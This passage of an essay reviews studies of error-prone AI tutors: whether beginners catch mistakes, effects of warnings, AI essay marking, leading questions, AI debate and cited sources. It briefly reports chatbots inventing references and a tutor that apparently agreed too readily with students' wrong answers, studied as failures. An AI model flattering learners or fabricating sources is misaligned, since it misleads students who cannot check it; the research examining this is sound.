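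That is weak evidence that students can cope with a tutor's mistakes. People soon become suspicious of a tutor that is always wrong, but they come to trust a real tutor because it is usually right. The learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly more than those who got no feedback. The final test also repeated the questions from the first test, so it didn't show whether learners could solve new problems.

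### Checking takes the knowledge the student lacks

To check what a tutor says about a topic, a student needs to know something about that topic, which is what the student came to learn. Many of the statistics learners compared the chatbot's replies with what they already believed and saw no need to look further if nothing clashed, but very little clashes with what a beginner believes. Others accepted replies because they assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did.

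The effects of prior knowledge fit this explanation. In the statistics study, practice scores fell further among people who knew less at the start. In Steinbach and colleagues' trial, learners who knew more beforehand were better at recognising inaccurate feedback, although they didn't learn measurably more from it. In the econometrics coursework, academically stronger students and those more sceptical of AI were more likely to find the error.

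Students can't rely on intuition to catch a tutor's errors in a subject they don't know. Education Week (2024) describes a chatbot's account of the skirmish that began the American Revolution in 1775. The chatbot attributed the first shot to "an unknown British soldier" and reported that two or three British soldiers died. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldiers died, but the chatbot's claims don't sound odd to someone who hasn't studied the battle. Students' sense of having understood is also unreliable. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) cites an experiment in which students who watched videos containing misconceptions felt they had understood as much as students who watched correct ones. This fits the finding that the Turkish students misjudged how much they had learned.

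Students can notice some tutor errors much more easily than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined AI feedback on statistics exams, describes a student who wrote €0.30 where the expected answer was 30 cents. Most students would see that this answer is correct even if the feedback marked it wrong, but they would see no obvious error in a fluent explanation of the wrong concept.

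In language learning, the rate of misleading explanations may be fairly low. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026), reviewers found about 95% of explanations from three AI systems acceptable. They rejected explanations for faults such as stating a wrong rule, pointing to the wrong place or proposing an invalid correction. But at that rate, the chance that at least one of 12 explanations is bad could be nearly half, and a beginner wouldn't know which one.

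Li suggests introducing chatbots only after students have learned the basics. The Harvard physics researchers favoured AI tutoring for first introductions, but they gave their tutor correct solutions, while Li and colleagues deliberately put errors in theirs. Together, the studies suggest that beginners should use an AI tutor only for material that a teacher has supplied and checked.

The format of an explanation may also affect how well students can judge it. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, showed 1,222 people the same passages as an encyclopedia entry, as text that a chatbot appeared to type, or as speech from a voice assistant. People were generally better at telling accurate passages from inaccurate ones in the encyclopedia format. The difference between the encyclopedia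 and the chatbot was statistically clear in only one of the two experiments, and participants watched the chatbot without talking to it. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found that people could distinguish true from false health information in every format. Putting the tutor's explanations on a static page might help a little, but it won't give beginners the knowledge they need to check them.

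### Warnings and lessons about AI

Many students already know that AI makes mistakes, so a general warning is mostly repetition. In a King's College London poll, 85% of students who used AI had found problems in its work, but only 15% of students said they always checked it, according to Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content*.

Warning students that a tutor can be wrong can change what they do, though not always usefully. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports an experiment in which 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo practised algebra with hints from a cartoon fox. The hints were pre-written and correct. Some students, chosen at random, read that the fox could make mistakes, while the rest were told only to read its messages carefully. The warning seems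 to have led students to ask the fox for more help. Those who read it requested 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, and made about as many errors.

Reminding students to check the tutor as they read its replies may work better. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4 tutor, instructed not to give direct solutions, in a database course at a Canadian university. Most of the 199 students who completed the assignment used the tutor. They answered a difficult multiple-choice question alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. The tutor often explained the question badly, and students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1. Scores fell by 0.05 among students whose tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them, and by 0.14 among the others. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and students may learn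 to ignore a sentence that appears under every message.

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot that always sounded unsure led fewer learners to adopt its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Shorter replies helped learners notice faulty reasoning but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often. If a tutor sounds equally unsure about the rule for "el problema" and the meaning of a poem, the student can't use its hesitation to decide which reply to check.

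More specific warnings can help, but people can also misapply them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) taught users where a model tends to fail. They became better at predicting its errors in ten subjects but worse in four, apparently because they applied the descriptions of its failures to questions that didn't fit.

Schools can also teach students how to question a chatbot. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with French pupils aged 13 to 15. Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to solve science problems. Some of the suggested prompts left out important details, so the chatbot tended to give vague answers. When pupils used one of these prompts, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop group also judged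 the answers more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems.

The school assigned the 116 pupils in whole classes by timetable, and some who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may not have been fully comparable. The larger limit is that pupils who don't know the science can spot a vague answer but have no similar clue that a precise one is false, and the workshop didn't teach them to verify facts elsewhere.

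### When teachers disagree about the right answer

For essays, researchers usually judge an AI by comparing its marks with a teacher's. A team led by the University of Cambridge compared marks on more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities, using three leading AI systems as of April 2026. The systems chose the same degree band as the human marker between 35% and 65% of the time. They undervalued the best essays, overvalued the weakest, and gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports another study, in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people did.

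These comparisons treat the human mark as correct, but a second human might have given a different one. At some of the universities, the best AI system agreed with the markers about as closely as markers can be expected to agree with one another. People disagree even when marking short science answers. When Clerc and colleagues had several people score a sample of these answers as wrong, partly right or right, the scorers' agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

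A simple model shows how disagreement limits the comparison. Treat each mark as the sum of a judgement that all markers share and a personal part that varies independently from marker to marker. Let r be the correlation between two equally reliable markers, which is 1 when their marks rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. If an AI reproduced the shared judgement perfectly, then

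correlation between the AI and one marker = √r.

With r = 0.64, this perfect AI would correlate with a single marker at only 0.8. To get closer to 1, it would have to copy that marker's personal preferences. An AI that correlated with the marker at 0.64, as another person would, might be about as accurate as one person, provided its errors were also independent of the marker's.

Even when markers agree, they may be wrong. They may all prefer a familiar reading of *Hamlet* to an original one, for example. Unless a comment on an essay concerns a fact or a rule, calling it "correct" can therefore mean only that competent readers would broadly agree with it.

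The AI's errors are also more uniform than people's. If one teacher likes long sentences and another likes short ones, a student who has both over several years hears both views. An AI tutor's bias towards long sentences affects every student who uses it. Students who revise to match its feedback may all drift towards the same style, and high average agreement with human markers wouldn't reveal this.

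Feedback can be useful even if nobody can call it correct. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 undergraduates who wrote 1,366 essays. For some of the essays, teaching assistants received AI suggestions that they could adopt, edit or ignore. Students whose assistants had these suggestions wrote revisions 0.50 SD better than students whose assistants worked without AI. The assistants could remove bad advice, so the trial doesn't show how well the AI would have done alone. The students also had the feedback in front of them as they revised, so the result is about practice performance, not how well they could write the next essay unaided.

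An AI that comments only on what a student has written can miss what the student avoids. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) points out that language learners may avoid structures they find difficult. A student who never uses the subjunctive makes no mistakes with it, so a tutor that only corrects errors will never bring it up. A teacher who knows the student might set an exercise that requires it.

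### Questions that contain a false claim

Withholding tutors may seem safer in these subjects because a question asserts less than an answer does. The chatbot made a false claim when it blamed a British soldier for the first shot in 1775. If it had instead asked what evidence survives from each side, the student might have discovered that the matter is unsettled. Asking how a student reads a poem likewise leaves the interpretation to the student. Language teachers have another reason to ask questions. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* describes research suggesting that learners engage most when a teacher helps them rework a faulty sentence without immediately supplying the correct form.

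A tutor's question can take a false claim for granted. If a tutor asks, "Was the British soldier who fired first acting on orders?", a student who answers either yes or no has accepted that a British soldier fired first. A chemistry tutor might ask how much energy is released when a certain bond breaks. Breaking a bond absorbs energy, but a student looking for a number has no reason to examine the rest of the question.

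A tutor can also confirm a student's mistake by building on it. If the student says that breaking bonds releases energy, and the tutor asks what happens to that energy next, the student will reasonably conclude that the first step was right. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research showing that feedback which approves a wrong answer is particularly harmful, because students find such errors harder to detect.

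Refusing to give solutions offers students limited protection. The Canadian database students scored lower after they talked to a tutor that was supposed to guide them without answering, yet their confidence in their answers rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. Bo and colleagues suspect that the tutor agreed too readily, because students often asked whether a particular option was correct. They didn't compare this tutor with one that gave answers, so a chatbot that chose an answer and explained it might have done more harm or less.

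The more a question steers a student, the more it can mislead. "What makes you think so?" can hardly mislead anyone, but it won't help a beginner who has never met the rule. "Which article goes with nouns ending in -a?" helps with most nouns because it points to a particular rule, but that rule is wrong for "problema". Open questions are therefore a good default for interpretation, where students should be forming their own views. For facts and rules that a beginner can't check, I don't think a leading question is safer than a statement. The tutor's software could check leading questions as it would statements, by having a model list what each question assumes and comparing that list with the course text before the student sees the question.

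### Letting students hear both sides

A student who can't judge one explanation may be able to choose between two that conflict. Researchers call this method debate, and have tested it mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI advisers argue for opposite answers, and a person who isn't an expert decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, assigning it to argue for the right answer only half the time.

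*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people and GPT-4o advisers. Participants judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, questioned the advisers over three rounds and judged again. With two advisers, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With one, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Participants who started out right kept their answer only 49.3% of the time when the single adviser was wrong.

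For tutoring, the comparison is unfair to the single adviser, because a tutor that was wrong half the time would never reach a classroom. The published results make it possible to estimate what a better one would do. Participants ended up right about 84% of the time when their adviser was right, and 37% when it was wrong. If an adviser is right with probability p, then

expected accuracy = 0.84 × p + 0.37 × (1 − p).

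This exceeds the 70% that participants reached with debate once p is above about 0.7. With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, it is about 82%. These figures are rough, because people might respond differently to an adviser they knew to be reliable, but they suggest that a beginner learning Spanish articles is better off with one accurate tutor than with two tutors, one of whom is always wrong. Debate is more promising for questions where the tutor does little better than guessing.

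*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar design with less familiar subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Its human experiments had 507 participants in all. People who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

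The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The debate group began below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of its gain may be a return to that level. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be chance with 80 to 90 people in each group. Even after the debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time.

A class that uses debate might do better to vote before discussing the question. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussion after reading the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Students' confidence could also help a teacher, since people who were more confident after the debate were right more often. Of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone.

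None of this measures whether debate helps with questions that experts dispute, because the researchers needed a known answer to score people against. In a literature lesson, debate would have a different aim. Two opposed readings of *Hamlet*, each tied to particular lines, show students that the question is open and what an argument about it looks like. The danger is false balance, as when a tutor stages a debate about whether "problema" is masculine, which would make a settled matter look like a matter of taste.

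### Sources and labels

Showing sources is an easier remedy, but the sources have to exist. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) cites an upper-level chemistry course in which students checked AI-generated references and found that only about half were real and correctly cited. A tutor that quotes from the course materials can avoid inventing references, but students can still be misled when the sources are real. The statistics learners had a textbook and a search engine and still missed most of the errors. The advisers in Rahman and colleagues' experiment cited real references even when they argued for the wrong answer, and they still persuaded people.

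Several of the Canadian students asked for a link to the exact passage, which might get more students to read it. The link would help most when the student can understand the passage, as with a grammar table that lists "problema" among the exceptions. In history or literature, two sources that disagree are more informative than one, which shows only that somebody holds the view.

The tutor should also say which of its comments are opinions. For the shot in 1775, it should say that nobody knows. For the essay, it could say that some readers would cut the opening paragraph and others would keep it as a way into the argument. Li and colleagues' work on an uncertain chatbot suggests that the tutor should reserve such labels for questions that are really in dispute, rather than attach them to everything. However, a model that is confidently wrong about a rule won't label the rule as doubtful.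 I know of no trial that has tested selective labels with students.

### What a teacher's sample can show

Teachers can catch errors that students can't because they already know the subject. But reading only the conversations in which a student objected works badly with beginners. If students report only 15% of errors, then in most of the conversations that went wrong the student won't object, and may even thank the tutor. In these subjects, a school needs someone who teaches the subject to read a random sample of conversations, paying extra attention to topics that beginners are meeting for the first time.

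One teacher isn't enough to check a tutor's comments on essays. Suppose two teachers independently read 100 comments, both reject 4, and disagree about another 15. The 4 are probably bad advice, and the school should ask the company to fix whatever produced them. The 15 are matters of judgement, and the tutor should present them that way. A teacher working alone would have rejected 11 or 12 comments on average, with no way to tell the bad advice from advice a colleague would have given.
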